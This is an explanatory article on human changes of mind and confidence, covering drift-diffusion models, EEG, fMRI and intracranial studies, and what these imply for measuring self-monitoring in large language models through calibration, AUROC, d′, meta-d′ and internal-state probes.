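# What the neuroscience of human changes of mind implies for AI self-monitoring

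## Decisions, confidence and how self-monitoring is measured

Error monitoring is the detection of one's own errors through an internal signal, without outside feedback. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1960s, along with the related abilities to judge how likely a choice is to be right and to reverse a choice that now looks wrong. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show similar behaviour. They give percentages for their confidence in their answers, and they sometimes retract an answer when a user asks whether it is right. The retraction may rest on an internal signal about the error, or it may be surface imitation, meaning that the model produces the language of doubt or correction from cues in the text without such a signal. Telling these apart requires some vocabulary from psychology and a rough picture of how the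 networks work.

### A choice and the doubt that follows it

In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016), four participants judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was drifting left or right. Only some of the dots moved together, so the direction could be hard to make out. Participants answered by moving a handle to one of four targets as soon as they felt ready. The target's side, left or right, gave the direction, and its position at the top or bottom gave high or low confidence. The dots vanished when the handle began to move. Most movements ran straight to a target, but a few started towards one target and then swerved to another, although the participants saw no more dots and had received no feedback on their choice.

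In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked a language model trivia questions, such as which city the actor David Soul came from. After the model answered, they showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked it to output Y if the answer was correct or N if it was not. Sometimes the model output N and, when asked for another answer, named a different city.

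Both cases begin with a choice, either the direction in which the handle first moves or the first city. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a choice already made is correct. A person who has picked "left" and now sees the dots plainly drifting right therefore has low confidence in that choice, however clear the motion is. The scoring in the dots experiment made the high-confidence target worth choosing only when the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Van den Berg and colleagues inferred that their participants used thresholds between 0.71 and 0.78, which is slightly cautious. The leading theory of confidence, the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, holds that people's reports follow this probability in general, but behavioural tests have had mixed results. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* reports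 evidence against it.

A change of mind is a reversal of a choice already made. A loss of confidence alone does not count, and participants in the dots experiment revised their confidence more often than their chosen direction. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) used another motion task to show that people can reverse a choice without receiving new evidence after making it (*Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*). A reversal can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so counting reversals does not measure error monitoring.

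Confidence and error monitoring seem closely related, but Yeung and Summerfield (2012) point out in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that researchers have studied them with quite different tasks. Work on confidence tends to use discriminations that stay hard however long people look, so participants end up unsure but are seldom certain they made a mistake. Work on error monitoring tends to use easy tasks under time pressure, where people press the wrong button and usually realise it at once. A model's wrong trivia answer is probably more like an error on a hard discrimination than like pressing the wrong button, which is a reason for caution in applying the human findings to models. Theories also differ on the source of confidence. First-order models derive it from the same signal that produced the choice, while second-order models derive it from a partly separate signal that can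 conflict with the first.

Doing a task well is different from knowing when one has done it well. Suppose one quiz contestant gets 60 of 100 questions right and can identify the 40 misses, while another gets 90 right but has no idea which ten answers were wrong. The first contestant knows less but is better at self-monitoring. Psychologists call performance on the task itself type 1 performance, and performance in judging one's own answers type 2, or metacognitive, performance.

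### What a transformer does with its own answer

Today's language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the network's internal state at that token and layer. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with open weights (anyone can download its parameters), has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each list. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. An experiment on a model's internal state therefore has to specify a token and a layer.

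Information moves between tokens through an operation called attention. In these models, the state at a token can draw on the states at earlier tokens but not later ones. Experimenters can make use of this restriction. In the trivia case, the first token after the answer is a line break, and the request to verify the answer comes after that. The state at this post-answer token can reflect the question and the whole answer, but not the request. If it contains an evaluation of the answer, the network computed that evaluation before any request for one appeared in the prompt.

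Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A generated answer therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The network uses the city's name in the same way as it uses the question when it computes later tokens. It cannot delete the name, so it can reverse its answer only by adding text that contradicts it.

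The probabilities from this process supply one measure of how strongly the network favoured its answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the network gave to the $k$-th token of its answer, in view of the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. For an answer of $n$ tokens, Kumaran and colleagues average the logarithms:

$$\text{average log-probability} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

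A value of zero means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and lower values mean less probable tokens. Dividing by $n$ keeps a long answer from looking improbable merely because it is long. This answer probability comes from generating the answer itself. It can disagree with verbal confidence, which is the further figure or phrase that a model generates when someone asks how sure it is.

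### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if it matches the frequency of success: of all the answers that carry a confidence of 80%, 80% should be right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The analyst sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

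$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Calibration doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 75% of its answers right and reports 75% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe the opposite case of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is badly calibrated, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can pick out every error.

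This second person has sensitivity, which is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have 70 and 50. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 60 against 70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, reached an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions even though its confidence was well above its accuracy.

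AUROC can be computed for any two classes, which often causes confusion. It may measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, or answers the model will later accept from those it will later reject. In the second case, a high AUROC means the score predicts the model's behaviour well, but the score may still be poor at detecting errors.

### A worked example: 100 answers, 25 of them wrong

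Often there is no graded confidence, only a yes or a no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, handles this case by splitting performance into two numbers. Suppose each answer leaves the judge with a noisy impression of its correctness, and these impressions form one bell curve for right answers and another, lower down the scale, for wrong ones. The judge accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and let z convert a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

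$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

With these definitions a negative c means a lean towards accepting.

Take 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong, and a judge who accepts 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. These are the rates that Kumaran and colleagues measured when Gemma 3 27B judged its own trivia answers. Since z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.68) is 0.47, d′ comes to 1.59 and c to −1.26. (The published values are 1.67 and −1.34, and the rounding of the two percentages explains most of the gap.)

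On average the judge accepts 73.5 of the 75 right answers and rejects 8 of the 25 wrong ones, so its verdict is correct 81.5% of the time. However, it accepts the other 17 wrong answers, and a judge that accepted every answer would be correct 75% of the time. The table shows what happens if sensitivity stays at 1.59 and only the cut-off moves.

| Judge | c | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Errors caught (of 25) | Overall agreement |
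|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | none | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| The judge in the example | −1.26 | 73.5 | 8 | 81.5% |
| Same d′, cut-off set for most agreement | −0.69 | 69.8 | 13.5 | 83.3% |
| Same d′, no lean either way | 0 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 78.6% |

When three in four answers are right, it makes sense for a judge to lean somewhat towards accepting them. The third row shows the lean that gives the highest agreement, and the judge in the example leans further than that. The last row is more informative, because it shows a judge that catches more than twice as many errors but gets a lower agreement score. Accepting answers tends to raise agreement whenever most of them are right, and this effect gets stronger as the model gets better at the task.

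Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with three commercial models from late 2025 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each model trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answers. This is slightly different from asking a model to judge an answer it can see. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, and its yes-or-no reports matched its results 90.7% of the time. That was the highest agreement of the three models, but its d′ was the lowest, at 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only 81.9% agreement but a d′ of 0.95. Reporting "yes" for every question would have matched Gemini's results 92.7% of the time, more often than Gemini's own reports did.

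d′ has weaknesses too. It swings widely near the ends of the scale: had the judge in the example accepted 99% of right answers and not 98%, d′ would have risen from 1.59 to 1.86. There is a deeper problem with the two bell curves. The theory assumes that they have the same width, which is often reasonable for telling left from right. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* why the assumption fails for judgments about one's own correctness. If the impressions behind the original choice follow equal bell curves, the impressions that separate right choices from wrong ones cannot, and d′ then shifts with the judge's general readiness to say yes, the very thing it should exclude. They recommend AUROC as the safer choice, since it assumes nothing about the shape of the curves. It does need graded scores to work well. From the bare yes-or-no verdicts above it would come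 out at only 0.65, because most pairs are ties.

### Correcting for how hard the task is

All of these measures of self-monitoring depend on how well the person performs the task. Someone who guesses the direction of motion at random will be right half the time, but only by luck, and according to signal detection theory they have no information that could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The same person will seem more self-aware on an easier task.

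Meta-d′ is an attempt to remove this effect. It starts from the ordinary d′ of the first task, here the ability to tell left from right. The analyst then calculates the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind the choice when rating confidence, would need to produce the observed ratings. That figure is meta-d′, and because it has the same units as d′, meta-d′ can be divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence the choice used. A ratio of 0.7 means that about 30% of the evidence was lost before the rating. The ratio can also exceed 1. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* that such values point to confidence drawing on information that did not drive the choice. This can happen when evidence arrives after the choice.

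Servajean and Servajean computed the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. Every ratio was below 1, though some were close. The models' confidence helped distinguish their errors from their correct answers, but less well than their choices would have allowed.

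Rahnev (2025) tested the correction on human data in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. Among 17 measures, uncorrected meta-d′ and AUROC both rose by more than two standard deviations on average as the stimuli became easier, while the ratio fell by only about 0.2. However, the ratio was unreliable from one day to the next, with a correlation between days of only 0.42 even with 400 trials per person. The theoretical ceiling may not be absolute either. *Blind Insight* reports on 33 people who could not tell grammatical from ungrammatical items better than chance. They were right about half the time when they had some confidence, but less often than chance when they said they were guessing, so their confidence carried some information that their choices did not.

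The main obstacle to using meta-d′ with language models is that it needs a task with two possible responses, and a trivia question has no fixed set of wrong answers. Studies of open-ended answers mostly use AUROC or a plain d′ instead, so a difference in scores between a strong model and a weak one may partly reflect how well each does the task.

### Reading and changing the internal state

The measures described so far use only the outputs of a person or a model. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine and alter its internal state, and four methods for doing this are common.

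A linear probe is a classifier that takes the internal state at one token and layer and predicts a label, for instance whether the answer is right. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher fits the weights on some answers and tests them on others, usually reporting an AUROC. If the probe predicts well on the test answers, the state contains information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. Careful researchers also check whether the wording of the question and answer predicts the label just as well.

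Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the network into another. In a typical experiment, the researcher runs the model normally, then again with the content of the answer blanked out, so that it can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researcher then copies in the state from the normal run at a single token and layer and checks whether the ability returns. If it does, that state carried enough information, in a form the rest of the network could use, to restore the behaviour.

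In ablation, by contrast, the researcher overwrites a state, often with its average over many other examples, and measures the effect on performance. If performance collapses, the network needed that state. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because a neighbouring token may hold a copy of the same information, which only ablating both would reveal.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it runs. Researchers often obtain the direction by subtracting the average state in one condition from the average state in another, such as unsure answers from confident ones. If adding more of the direction raises the model's stated confidence, the direction has some causal influence on confidence. But a strong enough push can put the model into states it would never reach on its own, so the direction may not be what normally determines the model's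 confidence.

Unlike the last three methods, a probe does not intervene in the network, which limits what it can establish. An internal state of several thousand numbers contains a great deal of information that is a by-product of other computations. Researchers train the probe to find any pattern that correlates with the label, but the network's later layers have fixed weights and may not use that pattern at all. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe could predict from some tokens shortly after the answer whether the model would accept the answer, yet restoring the original state at those tokens recovered none of the model's lost ability to detect errors.

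## How evidence keeps accumulating after a choice

In the dots experiment, the dots had already vanished when participants swerved from one target to another. Most research on quick changes of mind starts from the idea that the information that causes the change is still travelling through the nervous system when the hand begins to move. This idea extends the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical account of how people and animals make fast choices between two options.

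### The drift-diffusion model

A cloud in which only a few dots move together gives unreliable evidence from moment to moment. More dots may happen to drift left for a tenth of a second even though the overall motion is to the right. Someone who adds up the evidence over a longer period averages out much of this noise. In the drift-diffusion model, the decision-maker keeps a running total $x$ that starts at zero. Evidence for "right" raises the total and evidence for "left" lowers it. Over a short step of $\Delta t$ seconds, the total changes by

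$$\Delta x = \mu\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve. The drift, $\mu$, is the average evidence per second, and it is larger when more of the dots move together. The noise, $\sigma$, sets the size of the random fluctuations. These partly cancel each other out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of time, while the effect of the drift grows in proportion to time. This is why longer accumulation gives a more reliable total.

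The person chooses "right" when the total reaches an upper bound, $+B$, and "left" when it reaches a lower bound, $-B$. With $\sigma$ set to 1, the probability of a correct choice and the average time to reach a bound are

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu B}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{B}{\mu}\tanh(\mu B)$$

The bound represents how cautious the person is. With a drift of 1 per second and bounds at ±1, 88.1% of choices are correct and the average decision takes 0.76 seconds. Moving the bounds out to ±2 raises accuracy to 98.2% but lengthens the average decision to 1.93 seconds.

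The hand starts to move somewhat later than these times because signals take time to travel from the eye to wherever the brain adds them up, and a finished decision takes time to reach the muscles. Researchers call the sum of these delays the non-decision time. Based on recordings from single neurons in monkeys, the sensory delay is around 220 milliseconds and the motor delay is around 80.

In this form the model does not allow a change of mind, because accumulation stops at a bound and the total at that point always favours the chosen option. Self-correction in general is also puzzling, because if people have information good enough to correct a choice, one would expect them to have used it when making the choice.

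### Evidence in the pipeline

The delays can resolve this difficulty, as *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) showed with a simpler version of the dots task. Three people reported the direction of motion by moving a handle to one of two targets 20 centimetres away, and the dots again disappeared as soon as the hand started moving. Each person did at least 500 practice trials and then 1,500 test trials.

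The researchers recorded the hand's position a thousand times a second. They counted a change of mind when the path bulged far enough towards one target before ending at the other. To check that they weren't counting ordinary wobbles, they ran 400 trials in which all the dots moved together, and only two of those trials met the criterion. In the main experiment, most changes of mind corrected an error, although some turned a right choice into a wrong one. All three participants were more accurate at the end of the movement than at its start.

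The non-decision time in this experiment was 300 to 400 milliseconds. The dots stayed on the screen until the hand moved, so the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of motion came too late to affect the first choice. Resulaj and colleagues proposed that the brain processed this motion anyway and used it to confirm or reverse the choice.

The researchers could test the proposal because the dots were partly random, so on any given trial the display contained slightly more leftward or rightward motion than usual at particular moments. They compared these fluctuations with what people did. Fluctuations just after the dots appeared tended to agree with the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds before the hand moved had little to do with it. When people changed their minds, the early motion gave weaker support to the first choice, and the late motion tended to favour the side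 where the hand ended up. This is good evidence against two simpler explanations, that people reconsidered older evidence from memory or that they corrected a slip of the hand, because neither explains why the last dots before the movement should matter.

Resulaj and colleagues fitted these results with a model in which evidence keeps accumulating after the total reaches the first bound. Suppose the total has just reached $+B$ and the hand starts moving to the right. If late evidence then lowers the total by $\Delta B$, the total reaches a second bound and the person switches to the left. If the total has not fallen that far before a deadline, the choice stands. If $\Delta B$ equaled $B$, people would switch as soon as the total returned to zero. If it equaled $2B$, they would need as much net evidence for the new choice as they had needed for the old one. The fitted values for all three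 people lay between $B$ and $2B$.

### A worked example

Suppose the evidence total drifts towards the correct side at 1 per second, with noise of 1 per square-root second and bounds at ±1. Then 88.1% of first choices are right. Suppose also that 0.4 seconds of evidence is still unprocessed when the total reaches a bound. Its contribution is normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. As a simple rule, the person reverses the choice if the total has changed sign once this evidence is added.

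After a correct choice the total stands at +1, so only a late contribution below −1 can reverse it. After an error it stands at −1, so a contribution above +1 is enough. With $\Phi$ for the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point,

$$P(\text{reverse}\mid\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-0.4}{\sqrt{0.4}}\right) \approx 0.013, \qquad P(\text{reverse}\mid\text{error}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-0.4}{\sqrt{0.4}}\right) \approx 0.17$$

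Out of 1,000 choices, 881 are right at first and 119 are wrong. The late evidence corrects about 20 of the errors and reverses about 12 of the right choices, raising accuracy to 88.9%. An error is about thirteen times as likely to be reversed as a right choice, but more than a third of all reversals still turn a right choice into a wrong one, because right choices are so much more common.

The late evidence comes from the same dots as the early evidence and, on average, points in the correct direction, so it tends to contradict wrong choices and confirm right ones. This happens without any step in the calculation that detects errors. A person or machine whose reversals mostly correct errors may simply have processed more evidence, so this pattern alone is weak support for a separate error-monitoring mechanism.

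The rule in the example is a simplification. Resulaj and colleagues found that a rule of this kind predicted more changes of mind than their data showed. It also delayed every change until the evidence ran out, but some participants' hands turned early in the movement. The table compares this rule with one that has a second bound at $\Delta B = 1.5$, near the middle of the range that the three participants used, and a deadline of 0.4 seconds. The numbers are per 1,000 choices.

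| Drift per second | Right at first | Sign-change rule: corrected / spoiled | Second bound: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 28 / 28 | 9 / 9 |
| 0.5 | 731 | 28 / 21 | 10 / 6 |
| 1 | 881 | 20 / 12 | 8 / 3 |
| 2 | 982 | 7 / 2 | 3 / under 1 |

With zero drift, neither direction is correct, so half of the choices count as right by convention. The second bound removes well over half of the reversals at every drift up to 1. It also produces a small peak in the number of corrections at a drift of 0.5. Stronger motion makes late evidence more likely to reverse any given error, but it leaves fewer errors to reverse. In Resulaj and colleagues' data, corrections were also most common at intermediate motion strengths.

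### How far the pipeline account reaches

A second bound that is hard to reach makes sense if switching takes effort. A hand already halfway to one target has to travel a long way to reach the other. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* and found that the physical effort of a reversal affects people's changes of mind. How often people reverse therefore depends on the effort involved as well as on how good the late evidence is.

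When Resulaj and colleagues told two of their participants to respond more slowly, first choices became more accurate and changes of mind became rarer, as expected if the participants had moved their initial bounds outwards. In another version of the experiment, participants had to start moving on a beep, so the researchers set the time of the first choice. Early motion again influenced the first choice, and late motion influenced the revision.

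Three people is a small sample, but the basic result has held up in other laboratories. Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, tested 14 people with two or four possible directions. People were slower and less accurate with four directions but changed their minds about equally often. Changing their minds improved final accuracy in both conditions, especially at intermediate difficulty.

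*Perceptual change-of-mind decisions are sensitive to absolute evidence magnitude* (Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020) reports that changes of mind depend on the overall strength of the evidence, a result that is harder to explain with the basic drift-diffusion model. The running total in that model contains only the difference between the evidence for one option and the evidence for the other, so the drift stays the same if both become stronger by the same amount.

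Resulaj and colleagues say that their account does not cover someone who sees the motion correctly but confuses which target stands for which direction. It also does not cover someone who recalls a forgotten fact or decides to weigh the considerations differently. Many everyday changes of mind happen in one of these last two ways, as presumably do most corrections of a wrong trivia answer.

### Confidence from the same evidence

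Late evidence can lower or raise confidence in a choice without reversing it. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, each of the four targets represented both a direction and a confidence level, so participants could show such a shift by swerving from the high-confidence target to the low-confidence one for the same direction. Three participants did about 9,000 trials each and the fourth did 5,000. Depending on the participant, direction, confidence or both changed on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials. The participant who changed most often revised confidence alone on 5.0% of trials, direction alone on 2.6% and both on 1.3%.

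The model for this experiment has two running totals, one for "right" and one for "left", and the first to reach a bound decides the choice. Both totals draw on the same dots, so one tends to fall as the other rises. Confidence depends on how far behind the losing total is when the choice is made and on how long the choice took, since a quick choice usually means the motion was strong. The role of time explains the surprising finding that three of the four participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was strong. Strong motion makes both right and wrong choices quicker, and quicker choices inspire more confidence.

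Van den Berg and colleagues fitted this model to the first choices and then let the race continue for another 0.24 to 0.40 seconds, depending on the participant. With small adjustments to the thresholds, the extended model reproduced how often people changed direction and confidence. The adjustments mostly increased the evidence people needed to change their response. All four participants, for instance, needed more contrary evidence to change direction than was required to bring the total just past neutral. Three of the four corrected errors more often than they changed correct choices to wrong ones.

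The experiment also bears on whether confidence needs a second-order model. Van den Berg and colleagues measured how well each participant's confidence separated right first choices from wrong ones, using first the confidence target that the hand initially moved towards and then the one it finally reached. The final ratings separated them better in 18 of 19 comparisons, and the difference was statistically reliable in 13. Most experiments ask for confidence only after the choice, so they collect only the later kind of rating. From those ratings alone, a researcher could correctly conclude that confidence draws on information that the choice did not, but that information would just be a few hundred milliseconds of additional evidence from the same dots.

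Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, to follow a brain signal that triggers a choice when it builds up to a threshold, and found that the signal kept evolving after the choice. Participants could report their own errors without prompting, and the later course of the signal determined when they reported them and how accurately.

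After the choice, however, the signal mainly represented evidence that the choice had been wrong, so it no longer treated the two original options alike. Murphy and colleagues also found that a signal from the medial frontal cortex, around the time of the choice, fed into this later accumulation. Error reports therefore did not depend on sensory evidence alone. (The medial frontal signal belongs to a longer line of research on electrical responses to errors.)

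*Changing our minds about changes of mind* (Fleming, 2016), a commentary on both experiments, suggested that both theories may be correct. The tasks make this plausible. The movement task encourages people to keep weighing left against right while their hand is moving, and a request to report errors prompts them to consider whether they have just made one.

### One process or two, and what stops it

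Grogan, Vermeylen and colleagues (2026) tested the two possibilities against each other in *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*. Fourteen people judged the direction of moving dots within 1.5 seconds. The dots then stayed on the screen while participants rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "certain left" to "certain right". They had 0.7 seconds to give the rating in some blocks and 3 seconds in others. A rating on the opposite side from the first choice counted as a change of mind.

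The researchers compared four models. In two of them, confidence continues from the total that produced the choice, and in the other two it comes from a separate accumulation with its own starting point. Each pair includes one model in which accumulation after the choice ends after a certain length of time, and one in which it ends when the total reaches one of a new pair of bounds. These bounds move closer together as time passes, so less and less evidence is needed to reach them.

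The behavioural data clearly favoured models that stop accumulating evidence at a bound over models that stop at a time limit. Grogan and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter; lower scores are better. The models with bounds scored 28.5 points lower on average. They also reproduced the finding that slower ratings were less certain, which the time-limit models did not. People took an average of only 0.38 seconds to give their ratings, even when they had 3 seconds available. Under the shorter deadline, they changed their minds less often, and their confidence separated right from wrong choices less well.

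The behavioural data couldn't settle whether there was one process or two, because the two models with bounds differed by only 3 points, slightly in favour of separate processes. Grogan and colleagues turned to the centro-parietal positivity, a voltage on the scalp that grows as people accumulate evidence. On trials that participants later rated with more certainty, this signal was already larger about half a second before the first response. The single-process model reproduced this early difference, but the model with separate processes barely did. Both models also predicted a larger signal when people had more time for the rating, whereas the actual signal was larger when they had less.

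The journal eLife published the paper as a preprint together with its reviews. The editors call the evidence solid but consider the case for the stopping rule stronger than the case for a single process. One reviewer points out that the EEG result shows only that the confidence process has access to the state of the evidence before the choice. A separate process that reads this state and combines it with other cues, such as response time or how clear the dots looked, would also have access. The researchers tested one model that passes information between two processes, and it fitted the EEG data poorly, but many others are possible.

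The same reviewer notes that the match between models and EEG rests mostly on visual comparison, with no measure of how well each model fits. In the single-process model, evidence also had to accumulate more than twice as fast after the choice as before it (1.69 against 0.75). People may give more weight to late evidence, or the quick ratings may mostly reflect a judgment that was complete before the first response. The other reviewer objects to modelling choices that seem designed to improve the fit, including a delay that can take negative values. This reviewer also thinks the simulated signals add little, because a model that does not connect confidence to the evidence before the choice could not have predicted a difference at that stage.

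These objections seem fair. The study makes it unlikely that choice and confidence are completely separate, but it does not rule out a second-order process that starts from the first-order one. *Distinct neural markers of evidence accumulation index metacognitive processing before and after* (Stone, Mattingley and colleagues, 2024) reported different EEG markers before and after a choice, which is another reason to treat the question as open.

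### Where in the brain

In all but the last few of these experiments, the late evidence was whatever the brain was still processing when participants chose. Other researchers controlled the late evidence by showing more of it after the choice. Participants judged the direction of one burst of moving dots, saw a second burst moving in the same direction, and then rated from 0% to 100% how likely their first judgment was to be correct. The experiment combined three strengths of motion before the choice with three after it, giving nine conditions. Twenty-five people did the task in a behavioural session. The analysis of brain activity covered 22 of them, who did the task again during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

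A rating below 50% meant the person now thought the other direction more likely. In the scanner, this happened on 14.8% of trials when the second burst was weak and on 18.4% when it was strong. As expected, stronger motion in the second burst raised confidence after right choices and lowered it after errors. The payment scheme rewarded low confidence in wrong choices as well as high confidence in right ones, so the researchers could separate confidence from the money a participant could expect to win.

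Activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked how strongly the new evidence supported or contradicted the first choice. When the second burst of motion was stronger, activity rose after errors and fell after correct choices, whether the motion was leftward or rightward. Evidence from before the choice had no detectable effect in this region. Activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex, further forward and to the side, tracked the final confidence rating and statistically accounted for part of the link between the new evidence and that rating.

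This suggests that the posterior region tracks how far new evidence supports or undermines the choice, and the anterior region turns this into a judgment of confidence. The two roles are not fully separate. In one of the three anterior areas, the response to new evidence did not differ significantly from the posterior region's (p = 0.054). In an exploratory analysis, the posterior region also accounted for part of the link to confidence. Because the whole analysis is correlational, it cannot show that either region causes people to change their minds.

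*Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* reports a related fMRI result for decisions made in sequence. The anterior medial prefrontal cortex encoded confidence in the initial decision, and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring region further back, supported changes of mind. An analysis of how the regions influence each other suggested that a third region, the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, connects the two functions.

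fMRI is too slow to resolve what happens in the few hundred milliseconds around a choice. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, had access to much faster recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Twenty-four patients did the task, and the study includes data from 21 of them. They moved a computer mouse towards one of two targets to report the direction of the dots and then rated their confidence. The dots stayed visible during the movement, so patients could keep collecting evidence. They changed their minds on 9.64% of trials.

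The researchers looked for recording sites where activity rose after the dots appeared and rose faster on trials with quicker decisions, as expected if a site tracks accumulating evidence. Of the 102 sites that responded to the dots, 41 did so, and they were spread across all the regions studied. When the researchers pooled the sites within each region, two regions showed signs of both accumulation and confidence. In the pre-supplementary motor area, a part of the medial frontal cortex involved in planning movements, activity was related to confidence before the decision but no longer was by the time the mouse moved. In the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, activity was still related to confidence well after the decision. A model in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice also fitted the behaviour of 13 of 15 patients better than one in which accumulation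 stops at the choice.

Goueytes and colleagues conclude that evidence accumulates in the pre-supplementary motor area before a decision and in the insula after it. The comparison between the two regions is weak because doctors place electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them, and no patient had enough responsive sites in both regions for a direct statistical test. The confidence signal before the choice may also be misleading. The researchers sorted trials by ratings that patients gave later, so a difference could appear before the choice even if another region computed confidence afterwards.

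The evidence on changes of mind themselves is even weaker. Only 14 patients had more than ten usable trials with a reversal. In several regions, including the insula, activity before a reversal resembled activity before an ordinary decision, as if the patients were making a second decision. But when the researchers analyzed only the sites that behaved like accumulators, they found no significant effect.

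The intracranial recordings agree only in part with the fMRI experiment that used a second burst of dots. In that experiment, the pre-supplementary motor area responded most strongly to post-decision evidence, but Goueytes and colleagues found confidence signals there only before the decision. Differences in method may explain some of this. Goueytes and colleagues based their main analysis on correct trials, while the fMRI result depends on comparing correct choices with errors. The fMRI experiment also found a response in the right insula, which fits the recordings better. Together, the studies connect changes of mind to the medial frontal cortex, the anterior prefrontal cortex and the insula, but their findings still differ on what each region does and when.

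### Changes of mind without late evidence

If the pipeline account is right, changes of mind should stop within about 450 milliseconds of the dots disappearing, because the evidence in transit will have run out. Atiya and colleagues tested this by showing the dots for a fixed 800 milliseconds and telling eleven participants to respond only after the dots had disappeared. Each participant did 2,400 trials, moving a computer mouse to one of two targets.

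Participants changed their minds on about 3% of trials, a typical rate for this kind of task. In 82% of these trials, they began their first response after the dots had disappeared, and in 72% of those, they reversed it more than 450 milliseconds after the dots disappeared. These late reversals made up roughly 59% of all changes of mind in the experiment. At two intermediate levels of difficulty, people who changed their minds ended up at the correct target more often than expected by chance, so the late reversals were not just random mouse movements.

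In this experiment, changes of mind were most likely after slow first responses. Earlier studies had linked them to fast first responses, in which people commit before taking in much of the evidence.

Atiya and colleagues explain their results with a simulated brain circuit. One population of neurons favours "left" and another favours "right". Each inhibits the other, so normally one side wins and stays ahead. A third population monitors uncertainty by adding up the activity of the other two and sending equal excitation back to both. When the two sides are closely matched, the competition lasts longer and this feedback has time to build up. Strong feedback prevents either side from keeping its lead, and the circuit moves towards indecision. The feedback then fades and the competition resumes. Random fluctuations can now make the side that was behind win, and the hand changes course.

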